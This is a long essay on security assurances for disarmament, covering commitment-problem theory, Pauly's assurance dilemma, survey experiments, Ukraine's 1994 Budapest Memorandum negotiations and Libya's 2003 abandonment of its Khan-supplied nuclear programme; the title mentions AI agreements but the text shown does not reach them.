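# Security assurances for giving up weapons: the Budapest Memorandum, Libya's 2003 disarmament and their lessons for AI agreements

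## Security assurances and why a disarming state doubts them

A security assurance is a promise about another state's safety that carries no duty to fight for it. Governments have used such promises, usually alongside money, trade or an end to sanctions, to persuade other states to give up weapons or programmes to build them. A disarming state gives up its weapons within months or a few years, but the promise has to hold for decades, while the state has less to defend itself with. Two such bargains, with Ukraine in 1994 and with Libya in 2003, went wrong for the state that disarmed.

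Ukraine emerged from the Soviet Union in 1991 with the world's third largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. In January 1994 it agreed to send the warheads to Russia. That November it joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons, and on 5 December it signed the Budapest Memorandum, in which the United States, Britain and Russia gave it security assurances. Russia seized Crimea and fought in the Donbas in 2014, then launched an all-out invasion in 2022. CISAC's *Budapest Memorandum Myths* (2024), a retrospective from a Stanford University research centre, calls these actions gross violations of the memorandum.

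Muammar Qaddafi took power in Libya in a coup in 1969 and started a nuclear weapons programme the following year. In December 2003, after secret talks with the United States and Britain, he announced that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for an end to Libya's isolation. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a chapter of the political scientist Reid Pauly's book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), reconstructs the talks. In 2011, during a civil war, American and British air power helped topple Qaddafi.

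### Assurances and guarantees

Diplomats distinguish security guarantees from security assurances, though ordinary speech treats them as the same. A security guarantee is a promise to defend another state, if necessary by force. The familiar example is Article V of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member is an attack on all, as Sukin puts it in *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire*.

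An assurance stops short of that. A negative assurance is a promise not to attack or threaten a state. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy publicly pledged that the United States would not invade Cuba, and *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (Takei 2025) credits the pledge with making a settlement possible. A positive assurance is a promise to help a state if someone else attacks or threatens it. The United States and Britain gave Ukraine a limited one in 1994, when they promised to seek help for it from the UN Security Council but did not promise to send troops.

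A government that plans to attack in ten years can give a negative assurance as easily as one that has no wish to attack, so the recipient learns very little from the words alone. Hoffman, in *Assurances Are Not Guarantees*, concludes from the collapse of the Budapest Memorandum that governments should stop using assurances as a tool against the spread of nuclear weapons. Whether that is right depends on whether anything can make an assurance credible, a question political scientists were working on well before 2014.

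### The commitment problem

War destroys things both sides want, so there is nearly always some division of the disputed goods that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why governments sometimes fail to agree on one. The first is that each side hides what it knows about its own strength and resolve. The second is the commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would prefer fails because one side will later have reason to break it, and both know this.

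Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. They could agree to leave each other alone if there were a sheriff in town, but without one, neither can believe the other's word. People who deal with each other repeatedly can usually keep each other honest by punishing a cheat in the next round. This doesn't work for the gunslingers, even if they expect to meet many times, because the one who is killed can't retaliate. A disarmed state has the same problem if betrayal means conquest or the overthrow of its government.

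In Fearon's account, neither side has to be malicious or mistaken for distrust to arise. He assumes that the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly and that those motives never change, so the distrust comes from their situation. His historical example is Finland in 1939, when Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland that he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The islands were worth little to the Finns, but holding them would have strengthened the Soviet Union, and the Finns did not trust Stalin to refrain from using that strength to ask for more. They refused, and fought a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

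A state that hands over money is poorer, but a state that hands over its arsenal also weakens its position in every later negotiation. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out how large such a shift in power must be before bargaining breaks down. Suppose a state is strong now and will be weak later. To keep it from fighting now, the other side must offer at least as much as the state could win by fighting. The other side can make some concessions immediately but must promise the rest for later, and its promise is believable only up to what it would still be willing to give once it is the stronger party. If the immediate concessions and the believable part of the promise are together worth less than what fighting would bring, the strong state fights.

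In the simplest version, let *d* be the share of the prize that war destroys and *Δ* the amount by which the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase. If both sides are patient, bargaining fails when *Δ*(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, for example, bargaining fails when the shift is more than 25 percentage points, while a smaller shift leaves room for a deal.

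This is, up to a point, an argument for disarming in small steps. Powell reports a result of Fearon's that if each concession changes the military odds only smoothly, the two sides never fight. They avoid war because the stronger side raises its demands by just enough to leave the weaker side indifferent between giving in and fighting, so the weaker side gets peace but keeps losing ground. Nuclear disarmament probably does not change the odds that smoothly. Giving up the last few warheads may change almost everything, although going from a thousand to nine hundred changes little.

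### Threats that need a promise

Few states disarm for rewards alone. Usually they also face a threat of sanctions or force, which works only if they believe they will be spared if they comply. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), trace this point to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1966 that "any coercive threat requires corresponding assurances". "One more step and I shoot" gives the listener a reason to stop only if he believes that stopping will keep him alive. Schelling added that the promise is harder to make believable when the demand is for action. A gunman who says "move back a mile" also has to persuade his target that he won't then ask for a second mile.

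Pauly builds on this. The Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), which presents his article of that name, describes the coercer's promise as an understudied type of commitment problem. Pauly uses the term "assurance dilemma" for theYield problem that whatever makes a coercer's threat more believable tends to make its promise of restraint less believable. A fleet offshore is good evidence that the coercer can attack, but it gives the target little reason to expect the fleet to leave. In the theory chapter of his book, *The Assurance Dilemma*, Pauly describes the assurance as "the conditionality of the stick", which is separate from any carrot. On this view, lifting sanctions ends a punishment and should not count as a reward.

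Pauly gives several reasons why a government might punish a state that has just complied with its demands, although many theorists have assumed that a sensible government would not, since punishment takes money and sometimes lives. The coercer may have wanted war all along and used the negotiations as cover, as Japan did in 1941, when its diplomats kept talking in Washington after Tokyo had decided to fight. It may see that its enemy is now weaker and take advantage. Or it may want to warn other enemies, which was Henry Kissinger's argument in 1975 for air strikes on Cambodia even after the crew of the *Mayaguez*, an American ship seized by Cambodian forces, were safe.

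Even a sincere coercer can fail to deliver. Governments tend to have more than one complaint, so a state that concedes on its weapons may still face sanctions over human rights. Pauly's introduction, *When Do Threats Work?*, gives the example of South Africa, whose leaders saw no point in conceding on nuclear weapons during the 1980s because they expected the sanctions against apartheid to continue. Saddam Hussein told his advisers in the 1990s that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. When there are several coercers, one cannot promise on behalf of the rest. A confession can also bring new charges, because it reveals things the coercer did not know.

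To address each of these fears, Pauly recommends that the state making the threats tie each punishment to a single demand, keep potential spoilers under control, and reveal how much it already knows, so that the target gives away nothing new by confessing. He argues that remedies like these, more than fear after the invasion of Iraq, persuaded Libya to disarm in 2003.

Pauly cites estimates that American threats succeeded 18%, 29% or 31% of the time as evidence that threats alone do badly. Those figures show that coercion often fails, but not why, because bluffs or impossible demands would also produce low success rates. His case studies provide more of the support for his argument.

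Scholars disagree about how the assurance dilemma relates to the commitment problem. Pauly treats the dilemma as a special type of commitment problem, in which the target fears immediate punishment instead of a slow loss of bargaining power. Cebul and his co-authors treat the commitment problem as an especially stark case of a more general difficulty with assurances, which can arise even when a concession leaves the balance of power unchanged. The difference matters mainly for remedies. A third party that guarantees the weaker side's safety may make up for its lost power, but the guarantee does not help if the coercer cannot get its own legislature to lift sanctions.

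### A simple model of the bargain

Most of this fits into one inequality. Suppose a state is deciding whether to give up a weapon. Call the reward *R*, the chance that the other side will betray it *p*, the loss if that happens *L*, and the value of keeping the weapon *K*. The state should surrender the weapon if

*R* − *pL* > *K*.

Suppose *R* = 30, *L* = 100 and *K* = 10. The state gains from the deal only if 30 − 100*p* is more than 10, so *p* must be below 20%. At a 15% chance of betrayal, the deal is worth 15 to the state, more than the 10 it gets from keeping the weapon. At 25%, the deal is worth only 5, and the state should keep the weapon. The assurance therefore need not be perfect, and Pauly says that real targets likewise accept some risk of betrayal in every concession they make.

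A larger reward can make up for a weak promise, but the reward needed rises quickly with the risk of betrayal. A state that puts the chance of betrayal at 50% would need a reward above 60, twice what was on offer. If betrayal would mean the end of the regime and perhaps the death of its leader, *L* might be 1,000 instead of 100, which would lower the highest tolerable risk to 2%. The timing of the reward also matters. The calculation above assumes that the state keeps its 30 whatever happens later. If a betrayer can take the reward back, the highest tolerable risk drops from 20% to about 15%.

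Threats lower *K*, because a weapon that brings sanctions or air strikes is worth less to its owner. To illustrate the assurance dilemma, suppose a military build-up cuts *K* from 10 to zero. The state should now tolerate a risk of up to 30%, which by itself helps the coercer. But if the build-up also raises the state's estimate of *p* from 15% to 35%, a government that was ready to disarm will now refuse.

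The value of *p* depends on a calculation that the promiser will make later. The promiser will keep its word only while breaking it would lose more than it gained. Suppose it wants a province worth 40. While its neighbour is armed, taking the province would bring expected damage of 30, for a net gain of 10. Breaking the promise would also cost 20 in sanctions and lost trade. That is more than the gain, so the promiser keeps its promise, and the leader who made it may have been sincere.

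Once the neighbour disarms, the expected damage disappears and the gain rises from 10 to 40, but the promiser would still lose only 20 by breaking its promise. It had reason to keep the promise when it signed, and disarmament removes that reason. A careful government will therefore base its estimate of *p* on how the promiser will behave once the weapons are gone, and it should ask what would raise the promiser's loss above 40. The promiser's good record is weaker evidence than it looks, because its neighbour was still armed at the time.

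### How the risk grows after signature

Even a sound estimate of *p* can go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper about how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its progress in AI, identifies two ways this happens.

The power shift problem is that a promise believable under today's balance of power may not be kept once that balance changes. Disarmament itself changes the balance, as in the example above, and so can anything else that strengthens the promiser relative to the disarming state, such as faster economic growth or a new weapon. The promiser then has more to gain from breaking its promise, and penalties that looked heavy at signing may come to look trivial.

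The type shift problem is that the government that made a promise may change its aims or be replaced by one with different aims. Cebul and his co-authors give the example of Otto von Bismarck, who, after defeating Austria and France, spent years building a reputation for restraint so that Germany's neighbours would not unite against it. This worked for several decades, until his successors undid it. A type shift can happen without any change in the balance of power, since a new leader may want the province more or care less about sanctions.

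To guard against a power shift, the penalty for betrayal has to outweigh a gain that keeps growing, while to guard against a type shift, it has to hurt a future government whose aims are still unknown. Patell and Guest point out that penalties that are too small also don't help to distinguish governments that will keep their promises from those that won't, because an aggressive government can behave well until it is strong enough to renege.

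Both get worse over time. Suppose the chance of betrayal is only 2% a year. Over ten years it adds up to about 18%, just under the 20% limit in the worked example. It passes that limit by the twelfth year and reaches 33% over twenty years. These figures somewhat overstate the danger if a government cares less about a distant loss than an immediate one. They also assume that the yearly risk stays constant, but a shift of either kind would raise it.

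### Experiments on what makes an assurance believable

Most of the evidence above comes from history, where threats, promises and power all change together. Cebul and his co-authors tried to separate their effects in a March 2018 survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkaku Islands. China promised peaceful relations if Washington agreed and threatened "active measures" if it refused. The researchers randomly varied which country had military superiority in the region and whether China had kept to a 2020 deal with Vietnam over other islands or had gone back to press for more.

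Chinese superiority made the threat more believable, by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and the assurance less believable, by 0.18 points, which is the trade-off Pauly describes. A record of keeping the deal with Vietnam made the assurance more believable by 0.34 points and had no measurable effect on belief in the threat, so restraint did not look like weakness in this experiment. That record also made respondents about 13% less willing to resist China's demand.

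These effects are real but modest. China's record explained about 2% of the variation in how far people believed the assurance. Even respondents who read that China had kept its word to Vietnam rated the assurance, on average, near the middle of the scale, which is less confidence than a state would want before giving up a weapon. Greater power still helped the coercer overall. Respondents facing a stronger China were less inclined to resist, because its strength made the threat more credible by a larger margin than it made the assurance less credible. The researchers warn that this could reverse where the threat is already believable, since extra strength would then add little to the threat but still weaken the assurance.

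Takei points out a flaw in the design. In the version where China broke its deal with Vietnam, it had also behaved more aggressively, so respondents may have been reacting to the aggression rather than the broken promise. Takei's own experiment, on 1,515 American adults in May 2024, holds the behaviour constant. Each participant read that one country, either China or Japan, had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from that country's earlier commitment to peace. All then said how likely they would be to believe the country's commitments in future.

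For China, news of a broken commitment lowered average belief by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and the share of people who thought they would believe China fell by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the average fell from 3.07 to 2.91, and the share fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. People seem to be more forgiving of a friend than of a rival. If governments are too, a state judging how much a betrayal would hurt the promiser has to consider which other states would react. The promiser may care most about the reaction of its own allies, who are also the most likely to excuse it.

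The respondents in both experiments were members of the American public answering questions about islands and military budgets. Neither experiment put them in the position of a government giving up its arsenal. Cebul and his co-authors argue that officials think further ahead than the public and so should, if anything, give assurances more attention. This is plausible, but they did not test it on officials. In Takei's experiment, news of the broken commitment made respondents trust both governments less but did not measurably reduce their willingness to work with either. If a government loses trust but keeps its partners, breaking its word has not harmed it much.

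## What Ukraine and Libya gave up

Neither Ukraine nor Libya had a working nuclear force of its own when it agreed to disarm, though Ukraine was much closer to one. People often assume that *K*, the value of keeping the weapon, was large in both cases. They think Ukraine gave up an arsenal that would have kept Russia out, and Libya gave up a bomb, or nearly a bomb, that would have kept Qaddafi in power.

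### The weapons on Ukrainian soil

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads, the kind that long-range missiles and bombers carry, according to Snopes's *Did Ukraine Give Up Its Nuclear Power Through the Budapest Memorandum?* *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017) lists 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, made up of 130 SS-19s with six warheads each and 46 SS-24s with ten each. It also lists 44 heavy bombers and 1,068 nuclear cruise missiles for them. *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (Mearsheimer, 1993) lists the same missiles but only 30 bombers with 416 bombs, for a total of 1,656 warheads and bombs. The totals differ because people count the bombers' weapons differently.

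Another 2,883 weapons were tactical, meaning shorter-range arms for the battlefield. Their removal to Russia began in September 1991. President Leonid Kravchuk halted it in February 1992, during a dispute with Moscow over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. He complained that Ukraine could not check whether Russia was destroying the weapons it received. In April he and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, agreed that Ukrainians would help verify the destruction. Shipments resumed, and the last tactical weapons left before the deadline of 1 July. Their range made them better suited than intercontinental missiles to a war with a neighbour, and Ukraine had given them up more than two years before it signed the Budapest Memorandum.

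Ukraine took longer to give up its strategic weapons because it had begun to have doubts about disarming. Its parliament, the Rada, had declared in July 1990 that the country meant to become free of nuclear weapons. *Ukraine's Nuclear Backlash* (Blair, 1993) traces these doubts to the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, when the plotters sent the commander of Soviet ground forces to Kyiv with an ultimatum to obey or face the army. In November 1993 the Rada ratified START, the treaty cutting American and Soviet strategic arms, but agreed to give up only 42% of the warheads and 36% of the missiles until it had security guarantees and compensation. It dropped those conditions after the January 1994 agreement.

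The last warheads reached Russia in 1996. That June the American, Ukrainian and Russian defence ministers planted sunflowers on the site of a missile silo near Pervomaisk, a ceremony pictured in Budjeryn's *The Breach*.

### Who could launch them

Operational control of a weapon means being able to arm and launch it, not just having it on one's territory. In December 1991 the former Soviet republics put the strategic weapons under a joint command headed by Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov. He and Yeltsin had the authority to launch them. The leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were supposed to join in any launch decision by a special telephone line, but according to Kazakhstan's president, Yeltsin had signed a secret decree that let him skip the call in an emergency.

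Kravchuk wanted a way to stop a launch from Ukraine. In April 1992 the head of Khartron, a Kharkiv firm that designed missile guidance systems, told Ukraine's Defence Council that nobody could build a "blocking button" into the command system without Russia's agreement. By September Kravchuk had settled for exchanging codes with General Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine. Sinovets and Budjeryn point out that this worked only if the general chose to consult Kravchuk after an order came from Moscow.

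The Cato Institute quotes the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's official history, in which "no one denied" that launch authority stayed in Moscow, and concludes that the arsenal could not serve as a deterrent. That is true of the missiles as Ukraine inherited them, but less clear for the bombers. Soviet practice was to store the bombers' nuclear payloads about a mile from the airstrip, so control of them depended heavily on the guards' loyalty. Some of the cruise missiles had coded locks, but Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, dismissed these as "just gimmicks designed to buy time" and said the Ukrainian air force effectively had custody of both the planes and the missiles. However, Ukraine could not be sure of its own crews' loyalty either. In February 1992, six Su-24M bombers left a Ukrainian base, supposedly for an exercise in Belarus, but flew on to Russia and never returned.

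### What an independent deterrent would have taken

Ukraine could have acquired control of the nuclear weapons on its territory in 6 to 18 months, according to estimates collected by Sinovets and Budjeryn. Ukrainian factories had built the SS-24 missile and made some of the devices that blocked unauthorised launches, so the easiest route would have been to fit the SS-24s with a new guidance system and new locks.

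The SS-24 had a minimum range of about 2,700 kilometres, too long to hit anything in European Russia. The SS-19 could have hit targets there, since Soviet crews had tested it at around 1,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from its base at Khmelnytskyi to Moscow. But the SS-19s were due to wear out in 1998, Ukraine did not build them, and they ran on a toxic, corrosive liquid fuel. In *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances* (Arms Control Today, 2022), Budjeryn says that Ukraine could not have used the arsenal to deter Russia because of its missiles' ranges, and asks whether a threat to Vladivostok would have been credible. Her earlier work with Sinovets suggests that this is too strong for the SS-19s, at least until they wore out.

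Maintaining a nuclear deterrent was a bigger problem for Ukraine than assembling one. Ukraine had uranium mines, fifteen power reactors, close to 300 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and one of the largest missile factories in the former Soviet Union. According to unconfirmed reports, a warhead design also reached a Ukrainian missile bureau in late 1991. But Ukraine had no plants to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make warheads, and it would also have needed satellites for targeting and early warning.

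In mid-1993 Ukraine's space agency looked into building an enrichment plant, a warhead factory and a guidance system for the SS-24 missile. Its former director recalled in a 2017 interview that all three were feasible, at a cost of about $3 billion. The foreign ministry separately estimated that the inherited warheads would expire within five to ten years, after which Ukraine would have to spend $400–500 million a year reprocessing the material in them. An article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine, cites a 1993 Ukrainian study that estimated enrichment would take five to seven years to set up. On those figures, Ukraine would have had to start almost at once to have enrichment running before the warheads expired.

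None of this was impossible. Sinovets and Budjeryn note that India, Pakistan and North Korea all started with less and got there.

### The argument of 1993

Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thought Ukraine should try to keep a nuclear deterrent, with quiet American encouragement. He argued that a Ukrainian army might fight stubbornly but would lose, because Russia had about three times Ukraine's population and industrial output. He expected no Western state to offer a credible security guarantee, since extending deterrence to West Germany had already been hard and NATO was shrinking. That left nuclear weapons, which could deter Russia because a Ukraine facing defeat might use them and no Russian government could be confident that it wouldn't.

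He also asked whether Russia could disarm Ukraine in a surprise attack. If Russia destroyed every bomber and 90% of the missiles, thirteen SS-19s and five SS-24s would survive, with 128 warheads between them. Even if only one in ten got through, 13 would hit Russian cities. This assumes that Ukraine could launch the surviving missiles, which it could not do in 1993. It also includes 50 warheads on SS-24s that could not have reached European Russia. Without those, 78 warheads would survive and about eight would get through. Eight nuclear explosions would still deter almost any invader, so the SS-24s' range weakens his argument much less than Ukraine's lack of control over the missiles.

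Mearsheimer anticipated the objection that other states would follow Ukraine's example. He replied that states seek the bomb because they feel insecure, and that Washington could treat Ukraine as a special case because it was an heir to the Soviet arsenal. He conceded that the NPT would suffer, but thought preventing a war between Russia and Ukraine mattered more. He also accepted that deterrence might fail, with catastrophic results. He called relying on it a "Faustian bargain", but thought it better than a serious chance of conventional war between great powers.

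Mearsheimer's answer on preventive war is his least convincing. He argued that Russia would not attack before the weapons were ready, because Ukraine had a large army and might manage to fire something back, and because fallout would drift over Russia. But a Ukraine a year away from controlling its arsenal would have been a rising power in Powell's sense, and Russia would have been the strong state with a reason to attack before Ukraine gained that control. The deterrent looks good once it is finished, but the danger lies in the months before, when Moscow would have known what Kyiv was doing and would still have held the launch codes.

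Miller (1993), then at Harvard, replied in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* with *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He thought the case for the weapons rested on two claims: that they would stabilise a region prone to conflict, and that they would give Ukraine an ultimate guarantee against a much larger neighbour. He granted that neither claim was trivial but argued against both.

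Ukrainian politicians preferred Mearsheimer's article to Miller's. Sinovets and Budjeryn write that an organisation gave members of the Rada translations of both, and the next day the members asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

Mearsheimer's predictions were partly right. He thought Ukraine would inevitably keep its weapons whatever the West said, but within a year Ukraine had agreed to give them up. He was right that it would get no real guarantee, and he listed Crimea among the disputes that could lead to conflict.

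### What Ukrainian leaders thought the weapons were for

Sinovets and Budjeryn found very few plans for deterring Russia in the archives, despite the popularity of Mearsheimer's article. When the foreign ministry listed the pros and cons of keeping the weapons in February 1993, it included status and bargaining power among the benefits and put deterrence last. Anatoliy Lopata, a former chief of the general staff, told Sinovets and Budjeryn that nobody had ever asked his officers to work out how to take control of the missiles.

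Kravchuk saw the weapons mainly as a danger to Ukraine. He told a Canadian journalist that the country could become a hostage of its own missiles, and asked at a press conference why Ukrainians should suffer retaliation for a launch decided elsewhere. People clearly had Chernobyl in mind. Officials discussed keeping some missiles with conventional warheads, but found they could not accept threatening a city or a nuclear power station, which is roughly what deterrence requires.

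There was also a political objection to keeping the weapons. The Soviet chain of command ran straight to Moscow, and the diplomat who wrote the non-nuclear clause of the 1990 declaration argued that a country whose nuclear forces depended on Russia's could never be fully independent. General Volodymyr Tolubko, the one prominent advocate of deterrence, wanted to keep at least the 46 SS-24s, but even he thought Ukraine could afford them only in partnership with Russia. He seems to have wanted them to deter the United States. The foreign ministry replied that such a partnership would mean a military alliance with Moscow, which Ukraine was trying to escape.

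Even Yuriy Kostenko, who led the members of the Rada most reluctant to disarm, wanted to keep the SS-24s only until they wore out, to give Ukraine time to find other means of security. An American adviser to the Rada told visiting scientists that Ukrainians expected the United States to step in against a Russian invasion as long as there were nuclear weapons in the country. On this view, the weapons were useful because they kept American attention on Ukraine.

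These findings need some caution because many of the records are still secret, and several of the witnesses were explaining, twenty years or more later, a decision that much of the Ukrainian public had come to regret. Documents from the time do support them. Sinovets and Budjeryn conclude that Ukraine's leaders had never learned to think in terms of deterrence, but a government that had considered deterrence carefully and decided it lacked the means to try might have left a similar record.

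### If Ukraine had kept them

Keeping the weapons would have carried political and economic risks as well as a financial cost. In a document held by the National Security Archive, an American research institute, Ukrainian analysts warned that a nuclear Ukraine could unite Russia and the West against it. They thought sanctions highly probable and a full blockade possible, and expected Russia to stop maintaining the warheads and the liquid-fuelled missiles. Ukraine also depended on Russian fuel for the nuclear power stations that supplied about 30% of its energy.

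Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, argues that keeping the weapons would have cost Ukraine its Western support. If so, Ukraine would have faced Russia without the aid and weapons that helped it survive after 2022. The Lugar Center's *The Role of Nuclear Weapons During the Crisis in Ukraine* goes further, arguing that "far worse things would have happened long before 2014". Neither source is neutral, since Pifer represented the United States and the Lugar Center shares its name with the American programme that helped dismantle Soviet weapons. But the Ukrainian officials who feared isolation were writing at the time and had every reason to look for a way to keep the weapons.

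In 1994 Ukraine gave up the chance to try to build a nuclear deterrent, which was worth something, though much less than a finished arsenal. The popular story, which *Was Ukraine's Nuclear Disarmament a Blunder?* (Budjeryn, 2016) calls a "facile narrative", compares the Ukraine that Russia invaded with the same country plus 1,900 warheads. But by 2014 the inherited warheads would have expired, and the SS-19 missiles would have been sixteen years past their expected life. To have a deterrent, Ukraine would have had to get through the dangerous first year, then spend two decades building new missiles and warheads, probably under sanctions and with a wrecked economy. It might have managed this, as North Korea did, and if so it might well have been safe from invasion.

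### Libya's programme

According to Pauly's *They Will Laugh at Us*, Libya had parts for making a nuclear weapon but no finished weapon to hand over. It had bought most of the important parts from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

Libya had chosen to make its bomb fuel with gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope a weapon needs. In 1997 it ordered 20 complete centrifuges of an old Pakistani type and most of the components for 200 more. Two of a more advanced type followed in September 2000. Around the end of 2001 it paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for an entire plant with 10,000 of the advanced machines, which he was to complete by June 2003. By 2002 one group of nine centrifuges was working, and groups of 19 and 64 were partly built. Libyan engineers ran two successful tests that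 year, both without uranium.

Libya had plenty of raw uranium. Between 1978 and 1981 it imported 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate from Niger but declared only 1,000 tonnes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Khan's network also supplied blueprints for a Chinese warhead and several cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges use.

In October 2003 American and British intelligence had the German-owned ship *BBC China* stopped at Taranto, Italy, and removed five containers of centrifuge equipment bound for Libya. In December the Libyans showed visiting American and British experts the uranium hexafluoride and handed over the warhead designs. By September 2004 everything Khan had supplied had left the country.

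Libya already had chemical weapons, though not nuclear ones. In its December announcement, it promised to destroy the chemical stockpile, join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and destroy its missiles with ranges above 300 kilometres and payloads above 500 kilograms. By then, Libya had shown the visiting experts several dozen missile sites, including a secret production line for Scud C missiles set up with North Korean help.

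### How far Libya was from a bomb

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she describes a nuclear programme whose initiatives failed one after another because the Libyan state was too weak to run it. IAEA experts who visited around the end of the 1970s already found expensive equipment standing idle for lack of trained people. A uranium-conversion plant from Japan arrived in 1986 without assembly instructions, and Libya did not put it together until 1998.

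Some of the officials agreed with her that there had not been much of a programme, and thought Libya had done well out of the deal. Others told her it had been a serious effort. Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Matuq Matuq, who ran the programme in its last years, both said Libya had been about five years from a weapon. She calls that estimate clearly unrealistic, but says senior people may have believed it at the time.

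Pauly argues that a leader decides based on what he thinks he owns. If Qaddafi thought he was a few years from a bomb, he was giving up something he valued highly, and somebody had to convince him that he would be safe without it. Pauly makes this argument in reply to some historians who say that Qaddafi traded useless equipment for rewards. If they were right, the bargain would need little explaining, and other governments could learn little from it.

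The five-year estimate is weak evidence for this on its own. Matuq had reason to speak well of his own programme, and by the time of the interviews many officials felt cheated, which gave them a motive to exaggerate what Libya had given up. The payment to Khan is better evidence. Libya spent $100 million or more only two years before it disarmed, and governments do not usually spend that much on a project they consider hopeless. But Braut-Hegghammer reports allegations that some officials made money from the black-market purchases, so they could have kept the programme going for profit, whether or not they believed it would produce a bomb.

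### Two different kinds of asset

Ukraine had finished nuclear weapons but did not fully control them. Russia, a hostile neighbour, held the launch codes, and replacing everything Ukraine had inherited would later have been expensive. Ukraine could perhaps have put together a crude deterrent within 18 months. Libya had a nuclear programme but no weapons. It still had to learn how to enrich uranium, and even its most hopeful officials thought a bomb was five years away.

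The belief that Pauly stresses helps to explain why Qaddafi was so hard to reassure in 2003. It explains much less about how vulnerable he was in 2011, which depended on what Libya's programme would have produced by then. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that it would probably have produced nothing he could have used. Ukraine, by contrast, might have had a real deterrent by 2014, though at great cost and risk.

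## What Ukraine was promised in 1994

Ukraine's leaders had largely decided by the spring of 1992 to give up the nuclear weapons, and they spent the next two and a half years negotiating the terms. According to Pifer's account of the talks from the American side, *The Trilateral Process* (2011), Ukraine wanted security guarantees, payment for the uranium in the warheads, money to destroy the missiles and their silos, and a say in how and where they were destroyed. It got fairly firm answers on all of these except the security guarantees.

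### From Lisbon to the Trilateral Statement

When the Soviet Union broke up, the START treaty lost one of its two parties. On 23 May 1992, the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed the Lisbon Protocol, in which the four former Soviet republics took over the Soviet Union's duties under the treaty. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons "in the shortest possible time". In an accompanying letter to President George H. W. Bush, Kravchuk pledged to eliminate every nuclear weapon on Ukrainian soil within seven years. Ukraine had therefore committed to disarm before negotiating any assurance of its own. A senior Ukrainian diplomat whom Pifer cites later said that after Lisbon only the terms were open.

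James Baker, Bush's secretary of state, did not want to give Ukraine a security guarantee, because he expected the other former Soviet republics to ask for the same. James Timbie, a State Department adviser, proposed using promises Washington had already made. It had promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT, so Ukraine would get that promise automatically when it joined. He later suggested adding promises from the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 declaration of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), which the United States had already made to every other signatory. Baker agreed, provided the package contained nothing new.

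Ukraine kept asking for more. In July 1993 its deputy foreign minister, Borys Tarasyuk, proposed a treaty on security guarantees, and American officials refused. In *Filling the Security Void of the Budapest Memorandum*, the Ukrainian lawyer Soldatenko (2025) quotes one Ukrainian draft that would have obliged the other states to consult with the aim of helping Ukraine remove a threat to its borders and imposing sanctions on whoever had caused it.

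Russia and Ukraine first tried to settle the rest on their own. At Massandra in Crimea, in September 1993, Kravchuk and Yeltsin announced that Ukraine would send all its warheads to Russia within two years of ratifying START, and Russia would return the uranium as reactor fuel. The deal collapsed almost at once. Kravchuk's critics in Kyiv said he had given away too much. The Russians complained that Ukraine no longer agreed to hand over "all" the weapons, because Kravchuk's foreign policy adviser had reportedly struck that word from the text. After that, the Americans joined the negotiations directly.

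Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the resulting Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Warhead uranium can be diluted into reactor fuel, so Russia agreed to compensate Ukraine for the warheads with fuel rods. Within ten months, Russia would deliver rods containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium, and Ukraine would ship at least 200 warheads to Russia. Russia's atomic energy ministry could not afford to start, so the United States advanced it $60 million. The United States also promised Ukraine at least $175 million towards dismantling its missiles, bombers and silos. Ukrainian observers would watch Russia dismantle the warheads, which addressed the complaint Kravchuk had made in 1992.

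The presidents put two of the terms in private letters. Kravchuk promised that the last warhead would leave by 1 June 1996, a date he could not announce because of opposition in the Rada. Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical weapons that Ukraine had already given up, and he wanted this kept quiet in case other republics asked for the same. The next month, officials set the sum at $400–520 million of debt relief. This cost Russia less than it appears to, because Ukraine owed $1.5–2 billion for gas and the American envoy Strobe Talbott had already pointed out to the Russians that they were unlikely to collect it.

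Even then Kravchuk nearly withdrew. Clinton stopped in Kyiv two days before the signing and told him that backing out would badly damage Ukraine's relations with the United States.

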